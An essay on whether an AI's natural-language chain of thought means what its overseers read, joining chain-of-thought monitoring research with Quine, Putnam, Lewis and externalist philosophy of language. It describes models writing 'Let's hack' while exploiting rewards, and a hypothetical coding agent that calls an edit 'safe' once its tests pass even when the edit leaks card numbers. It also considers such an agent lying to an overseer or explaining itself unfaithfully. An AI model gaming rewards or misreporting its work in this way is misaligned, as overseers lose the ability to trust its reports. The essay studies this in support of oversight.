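# Does requiring AI systems to speak natural language guarantee that their words mean what we read?

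## What would it be for an AI's words to mean what we read?

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. The people responsible for such a system read that text, or have another AI system read it, to learn what the system is about to do and why. They assume that words like "safe", "approved" or "delete" in the text mean what they would mean if an English-speaking colleague had written them. Philosophers were arguing about how firmly anyone's use of words fixes their meaning long before language models existed. Machine-learning researchers have since seen the wording of models' reasoning move away from ordinary English during training.

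### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of mostly human writing.

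Further training then shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example texts. For R1, a reasoning model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, these included reasoning from a predecessor, R1-Zero, that human annotators had corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times without example reasoning to imitate. A program checks each result, and training raises the probability of whatever the model wrote on the way to a correct one. R1-Zero was trained only this way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that R1-Zero's reward came from matching the final answer or running the code, plus a check that the reasoning stood between the right markers. R1-Zero could write anything between those markers. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to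 read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 with the example texts and an extra reward for keeping to one language, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the difference between the two methods compactly. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. Supervised fine-tuning works on triples (x, z, y), so the model scores worse when its reasoning strays from the examples. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has only pairs (x, y), and in the simple case that they analyse, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. What training pushes up is then the probability of the right answer:

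P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning z. A clear English argument and an unreadable string count the same in it if they lead to the right answer equally often.

The text z, which a model writes for itself before giving its answer, is usually called the chain of thought. A model can make only limited progress on a problem in the computation behind a single token, so it writes an intermediate result, takes it back in as input and continues from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains in capability to techniques that let systems use more computing power on such intermediate steps.

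### Why overseers want the reasoning in words

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for reading models' chains of thought. Its signatories come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), among others. The case rests partly on the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading models use. Information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only through a token the model has written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. Models also tend to reason in text when the task doesn't strictly require it. And since outcome-based training doesn't directly reward the reasoning for looking good, the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the final answer. For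 example, models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning while exploiting flaws in their reward functions.

Public bodies also rely on the chain of thought. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call it the most informative monitoring signal at present. They also list human-readable reasoning among the properties that today's systems happen to have and could lose. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and its reasoning text.

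The feared alternative is latent reasoning, which UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes as reasoning entirely inside the model's internal state. That state consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can simply read as sentences. Some researchers call it "neuralese". It became the subject of a public quarrel in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a design that lets it do more computation before it has to write anything down. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that this would suggest Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought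 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki also worked on, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

If an AI reasons in words, we have a text to read, but we could still misread it. Korbak and colleagues can imagine systems using tokens with "completely different meanings that we are unable to decode". They expect humans to be able to understand what current systems write by default, because pretraining leaves a model with a strong tendency to use language as people do. To test that expectation, we first have to say what would count as the words meaning what we read.

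### One sentence, three questions

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that edits programs and runs commands, to maintain its payment software. Before submitting an edit, the agent writes "the change is safe" in its chain of thought, and an overseer reads this and lets the edit through. At first, the agent writes the sentence roughly when a careful engineer would, after looking for ways the edit could lose money or expose customers' data. The company then trains the agent further, using outcome-based reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on whether the automatic tests pass. By the end of training, the agent still writes the same sentence before submitting an edit, but it does so whenever the tests pass and at no other time.

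A sentence's *public meaning* is what it means in English, whoever or whatever produced it. "The change is safe" means that the change will do no harm, and it would mean that even if the wind had scratched it in the sand. Training one agent can't alter this. (Whether the English-speaking community also determines what the *agent's* words refer to is a separate dispute, over externalism.) Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that chains of thought are in a sense "pre-interpreted", because they typically come as natural-language sentences that express whole propositions. Their public meaning makes a transcript easy to read, so ease of reading is weak evidence of anything beyond public meaning.

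*Does the model use the word as we do?* A model's use of a word consists of the inputs and internal states that lead the model to write it, together with what the model does after writing it. On this question the answer has gone from "roughly" to "no", although the two uses still agree much of the time:

| Situation | Careful engineer | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass; the code contains no hazard | writes "safe" | writes "safe" |
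| Tests pass; the code copies card numbers into a public log | withholds "safe" | writes "safe" |
| A test fails only because it is out of date; no hazard | writes "safe" | withholds "safe" |
| Tests fail; the code contains a hazard | withholds "safe" | withholds "safe" |

An overseer who sees only the first and last rows cannot tell the engineer's word from the agent's, and the second row is the dangerous one.

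Semantic drift occurs when a model's use of a word changes during training but the spelling stays the same. It is one form of language drift, which is any movement of a model's text away from human language in grammar, vocabulary or word use. Semantic drift also occurs in real models, such as a small one in Sullivan and Koller whose reasoning, after outcome-based training, conflates the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

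A reader has *semantic access* to a system when reading its words in their ordinary sense gives her true expectations about its states and behaviour. An overseer who reads "the change is safe" in the usual way expects that the agent has looked beyond the tests, that it would have held back an edit that exposed card numbers, and that it will stop calling the change safe if someone points out a danger the tests miss. After the training, all of these expectations are false, so she has lost semantic access.

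The definition concerns the overseer's beliefs about the system, so honest mistakes by the system don't violate it. An engineer can check an edit carefully, call it safe, and be wrong. A colleague who trusts her then has a false belief about the edit, but still correctly believes that she checked it, thinks it is safe, and will fix it when she hears of the problem. Similarly, an agent that makes honest mistakes may be a poor engineer, but its overseer still has semantic access.

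The definition also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a language model has a mind. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized propositional attitudes", which include goals and representations of the world in a sense broad enough to cover a thermostat. States of that sort are enough here, because there is a fact about whether the agent has an internal state that registers the exposed card numbers and whether that state affects what it submits.

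We define access by the third question rather than the second because sameness of use is neither necessary nor sufficient for what an overseer needs. A model might arrive at "safe" by an internal route that no engineer would recognise, and the overseer would lose nothing as long as all her expectations came true. But a liar can use words just as we do and still mislead her.

Where the agent works also matters. Suppose that of every 100 edits that pass the tests in the payment software, two contain a hazard that a careful reviewer would have caught. The overseer takes "safe" in its ordinary sense, and for 98 of those edits she is right. The company then moves the agent to an older program with sparse tests, where 30 in 100 contain such a hazard. The agent uses "safe" exactly as before, but the overseer now approves fifteen times as many hazardous edits because she still relies on the word.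 Her reading had worked for the payment software because its tests were good, but she had assumed it worked because the agent meant the same thing by "safe" as she did.

### Shifted meaning and its neighbours

An AI's text can mislead a reader, or leave her unable to understand it, in several other ways that call for different remedies. In the earlier example, the agent's edit copies card numbers into a public log. If the meaning of "safe" has shifted, the agent writes "the change is safe" because the tests passed, whether or not the edit exposes card numbers.

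To lie, the agent must write "the change is safe" while an internal state registers the exposed card numbers, and it must write the sentence to get the edit past the overseer. The lie works only because the overseer takes "safe" in its ordinary sense and the agent exploits that. If someone could search the agent's internal states, there would be a contrary assessment to find, whereas the same search might find none in an agent for which the meaning of "safe" has shifted.

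In an omission, the agent writes "the tests pass, so I will submit the edit", which is true, but doesn't mention the card numbers that an internal state had registered. In an unfaithful explanation, the agent writes "I am submitting this because I checked every file it touches", but the deciding factor was a note in the request that a manager had already approved the edit. Faithfulness is how far a written chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Chalmers considers the lack of it the most important limitation of chains of thought. He cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, which suggest that models often make false claims about the reasons for their answers, and adds that chains of thought are likely to be highly incomplete. In both cases, every word can keep its usual use even though the sentences give a false account of the process or leave part of it out.

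Gibberish is a failure of legibility, which is how well a human or another model can follow a text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which one line reads simply "Ear illusions." A reader who meets this knows at once that she hasn't understood. A shifted word gives her no such signal, so it can do its damage in a transcript that looks immaculate. (Text can also carry information outside its meaning altogether, for instance in the choice between synonyms.)

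*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts the failures of chain-of-thought monitoring into three levels. The text may omit information that a monitor needs to predict the model's behaviour; it may contain the information in a form that humans and other models can't easily understand; or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still predict wrongly. Gibberish belongs to the second level. Semantic drift is harder to place. The agent's "safe" carries information, since it indicates quite reliably that the tests passed, and the sentence is legible, so the overseer's mistake looks like a third-level failure. But a monitor with better English would make the same mistake, because the mistake is to read "safe" in its ordinary English sense. The monitor lacks evidence about how this agent uses the word.

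## Can everything a speaker says leave open what its words refer to?

An overseer who misreads the agent's "safe" lacks evidence about how the agent uses the word, but she can collect more by showing it new edits, questioning it and recording the answers. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even a complete record of everything a speaker would say in every possible situation leaves open what the speaker's individual words refer to. He also made the bolder claim that the record leaves open what many whole sentences mean. Further questioning could not close either gap, so an overseer needs to know whether these gaps matter.

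### Radical translation

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has met before. She has no interpreter, and the language is unrelated to any she knows. Her only evidence is what happens around the speakers and how they respond to it. Quine called this task *radical translation*.

A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she can't just wait for more remarks. People volunteer one remark at a time, so if the language also has a sentence for "Animal", she will never learn from volunteered remarks that the man would have agreed to it every time he said "Gavagai". She has to ask "Gavagai?" herself, in many situations, and note whether he agrees. (She must first find out which of his words means "yes". Quine's suggestion is to repeat the man's own remarks back to him and see how he usually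 answers.)

Quine used such answers to define *stimulus meaning*. A sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker is a pair of collections, one of all the patterns of stimulation, such as patterns of light reaching the eye, that would prompt him to agree to the sentence, and one of all those that would prompt him to disagree. Quine used patterns of light rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have much the same stimulus meaning, the linguist can translate one sentence by the other, with only the usual risk of error in generalising from samples.

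She can also identify some logical words. A word means "not" if adding it to any short sentence makes speakers reject what they had accepted, or accept what they had rejected. If her translations have people sincerely asserting "it is raining and it is not raining", she should suspect a mistranslation before concluding that they believe a contradiction. This applies the principle of charity, on which Donald Davidson later built a theory of interpretation.

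### Gavagai and the argument from below

So far the linguist has matched whole sentences, and Quine denied that this evidence supports the conclusion that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a momentary stage of a rabbit (a brief slice of the animal's life), undetached rabbit parts, and a portion of the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up. The man would agree to "Gavagai?" in the same situations whichever of these the word refers to. Pointing doesn't help, because someone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and to a part of it.

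The linguist might try to count. She points once, points again a minute later, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that one. A rabbit lasts for a minute and a momentary stage doesn't, so a "yes" looks decisive. But to ask the question she needs the local phrase for "is the same as", and she has had to guess at that phrase too. Two translation manuals can make different guesses that cancel out:

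| Expression | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| the word "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| the phrase in her question | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| the whole sentence | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage |

The man's "yes" fits both manuals. They disagree about both expressions and agree about when the sentence is true.

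Quine thought that similar adjustments elsewhere in the language could accommodate the answers to any other questions the linguist might ask. His thesis of the *inscrutability of reference* is that all the evidence about whole sentences leaves open what their individual words refer to. On his view, there is no further fact for the linguist to discover. Working linguists would assume that a short, common word stands for the whole animal. Quine accepted this as a working rule but denied that it describes a fact about the speakers.

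Philosophers call this the argument from below because it starts from the parts of sentences. Quine generalized it in "Ontological Relativity" (1968) with what he called a proxy function, a rule that pairs every object with exactly one proxy. For example, a proxy function could pair each physical object with the rest of the universe. If we then take "rabbit" to be true of the proxies of rabbits instead of rabbits, and reinterpret all the other words to match, the true sentences stay true.

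### The argument from above

Quine's argument for his bolder thesis starts with physics. He held that several theories of the world would be equally good even given all the observations anyone could ever make. Suppose the linguist's hosts have a physics of their own. She can match their observation sentences to hers one at a time. But observations can test a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass" only together with many other sentences, so she can justify her translations of such sentences only as a group. If she translates one of them oddly, she can compensate by translating another oddly.

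Two translation manuals could then fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate the same sentence in ways that no one would call equivalent. Quine allowed that one translation might be true and the other false, provided that no stimulation would lead a speaker to accept either. This thesis, the *indeterminacy of translation*, goes beyond the gavagai example, where the manuals disagree about words but give sentences that are true in the same circumstances. Quine later called it the more serious and controversial of the two theses.

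The claim also has less support. Quine never produced two such manuals for a real language, which he said would take a second complete effort of translation. He argued instead from how little evidence there is for any manual. With a language model the second effort is feasible, and researchers have trained two "translators" for one model. A critic can also object that physicists choose between theories that fit all the data, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about molecules. Quine answered that a physicist always works within some theory and judges sentences true according to it, whereas we ask what a foreigner meant without having settled on any manual. Quine deliberately kept his linguist from looking inside the speaker's head, and his answer will satisfy only someone who already agrees that nothing except dispositions to speak could favour one manual over another.

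Quine also conceded that the more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker can currently observe, the less its translations can diverge. Translations of "Gavagai" as a whole sentence can hardly diverge at all. The problem arises with sentences that speakers connect mainly to other sentences, where translations can diverge more.

### Putnam's argument

Rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts are all in the same place. In *Models and Reality*, the philosopher Putnam (1980) argued that, on a common picture of how language relates to the world, the things a word could refer to vary much more widely than that. His argument is roughly as follows.

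1. No supernatural power of the mind attaches words to things. If anything determines what a speaker's words refer to, it is the speaker's use of the language.
2. Use supplies two sorts of constraint. *Operational* constraints require sentences about observations and measurements to come out right. *Theoretical* constraints require the sentences of the speaker's theory to come out true, and we may suppose that this theory is the ideal one that science would reach in the limit.
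3. If one assignment of referents to words meets both sorts of constraint, many others do too.
4. So use doesn't single out one assignment, and nothing else is available to do it.

For the third premise, Putnam drew on a theorem about formal theories by Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem. In set theory, one can prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Yet the theorem implies that the axioms of set theory, if consistent, are also true on an interpretation that contains only as many objects as there are whole numbers. Putnam extended this reasoning to all of science, and then to the words "cat" and "dog". One can swap what these two words refer to, so that "cat" refers to dogs, and adjust what all the other words refer to so that everything we believe remains true.

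Putnam's target was metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one we could never improve, might still be false. He didn't conclude that our word "cat" fails to refer to cats. He thought the trouble came from assuming that everything about how a language is used could be settled and the language could still lack an interpretation: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

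Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found that conclusion incredible and looked for the faulty step. He also pointed out that the argument doesn't need a deep theorem. Given one interpretation that makes a theory true, we can make others just by swapping objects one for one, and this is easy to check by hand.

### Reshuffling three objects

Suppose the only things to talk about are three edits the coding agent has made to the payment software. It changed the login page first, then the refund code, then the payment log, and it calls these edits "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma", in that order. The first two are harmless, but the log edit copies card numbers into a public file. Suppose also that the agent hasn't yet had its further training, so it uses "safe" as a careful engineer would.

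Now move every referent one step along a cycle, from login to refund, from refund to log, and from log back to login. Write π for this permutation, so that π(login) = refund. We apply π to the names, and also to the things that each predicate is true of:

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | login edit | refund edit |
| "Beta" | refund edit | log edit |
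| "Gamma" | log edit | login edit |
| "safe" is true of | login, refund | refund, log |

Every name now refers to the wrong edit, and "safe" is true of an edit that leaks card numbers. The sentences come out as follows:

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alpha is safe" | login is among {login, refund} | refund is among {refund, log} | true on both |
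| "Beta is safe" | refund is among {login, refund} | log is among {refund, log} | true on both |
| "Gamma is safe" | log is not among {login, refund} | login is not among {refund, log} | false on both |
| "Everything is safe" | log is an exception | login is an exception | false on both |

The same holds for every other sentence that we can build from these words. Write S for the things that "safe" is ordinarily true of, and π(S) for those things moved one step along. Because π never sends two objects to the same place,

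x is in S if and only if π(x) is in π(S),

so simple sentences keep their truth values. Whether a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" is true depends only on whether its parts are, so these sentences keep theirs. "Everything" and "something" cause no trouble either, because moving all three edits one step along still leaves us with all three edits. Predicates with two places work in the same way. For "was made before" to hold between two edits on the new interpretation, the edit one step back from the first must really have been made before the edit one step back from the second.

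The two interpretations would agree even if the facts were different, provided we define the new "safe" by a rule instead of by listing the facts as they happen to be. Under this rule, "safe" is true of an edit if and only if the edit one step back is harmless. Suppose the login edit had been dangerous. "Alpha is safe" would then have been false on the ordinary interpretation. It would also have been false on the new one, where "Alpha" refers to the refund edit, because the edit one step back from that is the login edit. The two interpretations therefore give each sentence the same *truth conditions*, which are the circumstances in which it would be true.

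Sentences are sure to keep their truth values only if we change the predicates to match the names. If we reassign the names but keep the meaning of "safe", "Beta is safe" means that the log edit is harmless, which is false.

### Do the words combine properly?

Gareth Evans attacked the gavagai argument in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by examining how words combine. Williams's *Gavagai again* (2007) sets out Evans's best-known case. If "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts, what must "white" be true of for "white rabbit" to apply in the right cases?

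Suppose "rabbit" is true of rabbit parts rather than whole rabbits. If "white" is true only of white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot will count as a white rabbit, because its foot is both white and a rabbit part. If "white" is true only of the parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" applies correctly but "white house" doesn't. If "white" is true of the parts of any white thing, "white house" applies correctly too, but the brown rabbit again counts as a white rabbit, because the parts of its white foot are both parts of a white thing and rabbit parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out a similar problem. A rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and also part of an ear, so "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would seem to be true.

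These cases show that Quine was too quick to assume that compensating adjustments would always be available, but they don't show that none are. Evans himself conceded that he had only found that some likely proposals failed. Williams responded by writing out complete rival interpretations for a fragment of English that includes tense, the basis of another of Evans's objections. On one of them, "rabbit" refers to momentary stages, and a stage counts as having run earlier if a suitably related earlier stage was running. Williams didn't think that one could prove these interpretations equivalent, sentence by sentence, to the ordinary one, and a full defence would have to cover the rest of the language.

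Putnam's permutation escapes Evans's objection altogether. If W is the set of white things and R the set of rabbits, then moving both along by π gives two sets that overlap in exactly the white rabbits moved along by π:

π(W) ∩ π(R) = π(W ∩ R)

So "white rabbit" needs no separate treatment. Rabbit parts cause a problem because a rabbit has many of them, so replacing a rabbit with its parts isn't a one-for-one exchange.

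### Is every constraint "just more theory"?

The obvious objection to the permutation is that dogs don't cause us to say "cat", and perhaps a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with our use of it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism* notes that Putnam himself had earlier relied on causality to fix what words refer to. He now replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "'Gamma' refers to the edit that causes the agent to write 'Gamma'" to our beliefs. On the ordinary interpretation, it is true of the log edit. But the permutation also reinterprets "causes", so that the word names a relation the login edit has to the agent's writing of "Gamma", and the sentence stays true. Putnam said that ruling this out would require "metaphysical glue" between the word "causes" and one particular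 relation.

Lewis replied that this confuses making our *theory* of the constraint come out true, which a reshuffled interpretation can always do, with conforming to the constraint itself. If reference requires causal connection, then "Gamma" has to be causally connected to its referent, however anyone interprets the word "causes".

I agree with Lewis only that a causal connection doesn't depend on our having words for it. For example, a fuel gauge follows the level in the tank because a float moves the needle, and it would still do so if nobody had a word for "moves".

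Putnam can keep asking what the words in any such answer refer to, and no answer will satisfy him if the debate allows this. As Lewis observed, an answer can be correct without winning that kind of debate.

Lewis's own constraint was based mainly on naturalness rather than causation. He thought some classes of things are more *natural* than others, because their members really resemble one another, and that natural classes are better candidates for reference. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other classes are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of those properties, so the class of cats is less natural than the class of things with charge, but much more natural than an arbitrary jumble. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink of his sentence, a nearby sparrow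 and his left shoe. On his view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our beliefs true and giving our words natural referents.

Lewis's appeal to natural classes rules out the swap of cats and dogs, although dogs are as natural a class as cats, because the swap makes other predicates pick out unnatural classes. "Purrs", for instance, would have to be true of just those dogs that the swap pairs with purring cats, and those dogs don't form a natural class. Putnam called such talk of elite classes "spooky", and Lewis's view does require us to accept that some classifications are better than others by nature. Someone who rejects that will have to look for another constraint on reference.

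Even those who accept that words tend to refer to more natural things still face Quine's gavagai problem. In a footnote, Lewis allowed that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. Williams points out that causal constraints don't help much either, because when a rabbit causes us to say something, its stages and parts usually help cause it too. So even the best replies may leave it partly open what our words refer to.

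### Which indeterminacy would mislead an overseer?

Suppose the reshuffled interpretation of the agent's words were as good as the ordinary one. When the agent writes "Beta is safe", the overseer expects the refund edit to do no harm. On the reshuffled interpretation, "Beta" refers to the edit that leaks card numbers, but the sentence is still true in exactly the cases where the refund edit is harmless, so her expectation is as good as before.

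The point holds generally. A reader who accepts some sentences expects the world to be in one of the situations in which they are all true. Two interpretations that give every sentence the same truth conditions pick out the same situations, so they give her the same expectations about the edits, the agent's internal states and what it will do next. The reinterpretation also changes nothing in the agent, so if it runs a command to undo Gamma, the computer restores the same file as before. A reshuffling of this kind therefore does not harm semantic access.

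Inscrutability of reference applies to people as well as machines. Quine remarked that a perverse and ingenious person could reinterpret a neighbour's English in the same way, yet we manage to communicate with our neighbours. If inscrutability were a reason to distrust an AI's chain of thought, it would be an equally good reason to distrust a colleague's email.

Putnam thought mathematicians should care about having many interpretations because some of them make different sentences true. His example was the statement that every set is "constructible", meaning that a certain step-by-step procedure can define it. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle this, and Putnam argued that, if only our use of words fixes their interpretation, the statement is true on some acceptable interpretations and false on others. Yet his construction gets every measurable physical quantity right, so an engineer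 who picked the "wrong" interpretation would never notice. For an overseer, differences in which sentences are true do harm when those sentences bear on the AI system's internals or future behavior.

"The change is safe" is such a sentence. After the agent's further training, it can be translated as "the change will do no harm" or as "the tests pass." For the edit that passes its tests and leaks card numbers, the first translation is false and the second is true. No other word has changed meaning to compensate, which is like reinterpreting the names in a language without reinterpreting the predicates to match. An overseer who chooses the first translation will expect things that don't happen.

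Strictly speaking, this isn't a case of Quine's indeterminacy at all. His rival manuals fit everything that a speaker would ever say, whereas one leaking edit is enough to separate these two. The overseer's trouble is only that her record is finite and may not yet include such an edit. (Whether even a perfect record of past use settles how a speaker will go on is a further question, which Saul Kripke raised.)

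Quine's concession about observation suggests that an overseer should worry most about sentences she can't easily check against what she observes. She can check "The tests pass" fairly directly, but "This is what the user really wants" is connected mostly to other sentences, so many more rival translations can fit the agent's behaviour so far. Some of those rivals may differ only in wording. Others will differ over which internal state underlies the sentence, and then at most one of them gives her true expectations about the agent, even if nothing the agent would ever say shows which. Quine's linguist could rely only on what speakers would say, but an overseer can also examine the network's internal states while it writes the sentence, and alter them to see how its behaviour changes.

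## Does learning from human text fix what a model's words refer to?

Quine allowed his linguist only the evidence of how speakers respond to what happens around them. In the 1970s, Putnam and other philosophers argued that what a word refers to also depends on where it came from and how other people use it, a view called *externalism*. Language models learn their words from text that people wrote about rabbits, payments and danger. If externalists are right, the word "safe" might refer to the same thing when a model uses it as when we do, simply because the model learned the word from our text.

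### Reference from outside the speaker

In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke attacked the view that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Someone who knows only that Feynman is some physicist or other can still use the name to refer to Feynman. In Kripke's rough account, somebody first gives a person the name in a kind of baptism. Others pick it up and pass it on, and this chain of communication connects today's speaker to Feynman. Kripke added that each speaker, on learning the name, must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

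Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of stuff in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid called "water" there has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double could have had the same thoughts and feelings about what they called "water". But the Earth man's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each word applied to whatever was the same liquid as the samples around its speakers.

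What a word refers to also depends on other people. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on English speakers who could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour and wrote in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) that it depends on "structured cooperation" between ordinary speakers and experts.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community whose doctors also apply "arthritis" to some ailments of the thigh. His statement could be true there, and the belief it expresses isn't about arthritis. So the community's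 usage helps determine what he thinks, even though he only partly understands the word.

### What a model could inherit

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models using the example of a student called Luke. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Ants at a picnic trace the same sentence in the sand by chance. The sentence has a meaning in English, but the ants haven't used it to say anything. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel.

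If Luke can refer to Peano with so little to go on, a model's lack of experience is no obstacle in itself. The case for inherited reference then runs as follows:

1. To refer to something, a speaker doesn't need to have met it, to recognise it or to have true beliefs about it. The word needs the right history, running through a speech community.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
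3. A model that learns from this text belongs to the speech community, in whatever sense reference requires.
4. So the model's words refer to what ours do.

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the first two steps and leave the third open. To support the third, they point out that models converse in ordinary ways, and they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages about Peano, most of us would probably accept that he was referring to Peano. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch gives a similar argument based on Kripke's account of names.

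Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think externalists built needlessly human requirements into their theories, such as Kripke's condition that speakers intend to preserve a word's reference. They propose that a system's word can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system associated with that word during training, even if the system has no intentions.

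### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Training text contains only the expressions, and they argue that these carry too little information for a learner to work out what speakers use them to communicate.

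Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages that two stranded people send each other, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander asks for help with a coconut catapult, and later for advice on fighting off a bear, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never connected these words with the things they refer to.

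Mandelkern and Linzen observe that this argument concerns what a model can learn, whereas they ask what its words refer to. Both arguments could succeed. The octopus's word "bear" might refer to bears because of how the islanders use it, even if the octopus had no idea what to do about a bear and so couldn't help an islander facing one.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning, which a model can learn from text. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea suggests that such a model could at least recommend a smaller coconut, or ask what colour the bear is before advising anyone to climb a tree. There is evidence that text carries more information than Bender and Koller's argument assumes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found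 that the model Llama-2 has orderly internal representations of places and times.

Bender and Koller also allowed that a learner might get further with more than text alone. Their example was program code accompanied by unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. The coding agent also learns from test results, so its word "safe" becomes connected with something beyond text, namely passing tests. But the overseer wanted the word to be connected with the absence of harm.

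### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. On this view, a model's output would be meaningless even if the model had learned everything text can teach.

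They support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sports, and they naturally think that is what she means. Most people would still judge that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention decided which "bat" she used. They intend the point to generalise, because any string of marks could have meant anything under some convention. Something has to connect a particular use with one convention, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do it. These attitudes needn't be conscious; it is enough that a thought about the animal leads Sita to say "bat".

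They support the second premise by describing how models process text. A tokenizer splits text into tokens based on how often strings occur, so a token need not be a unit of meaning. Each token gets one numerical code, so "bat" has the same code whether it means the animal or the equipment. Training then teaches the model to predict these codes. When the output seems meaningful, they argue, the reader has supplied an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

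Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the externalists that Kripke himself required an intention to preserve reference, so a history of use isn't enough to fix what a word refers to. They also argue that Cappelen and Dever's view gives the wrong result for a name like "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If the boxer Muhammad Ali dominates the training text, the view implies that when a model tells another Muhammad his credit score, its output is about Ali.

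The argument from token codes is weak because it describes only the first step of the computation. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a transformer then computes a representation of each word in its context. Training pushes the representation of "racket" one way when it appears near "tennis" and another way when it appears near "din", so the two words spelled "racket" differ inside the model.

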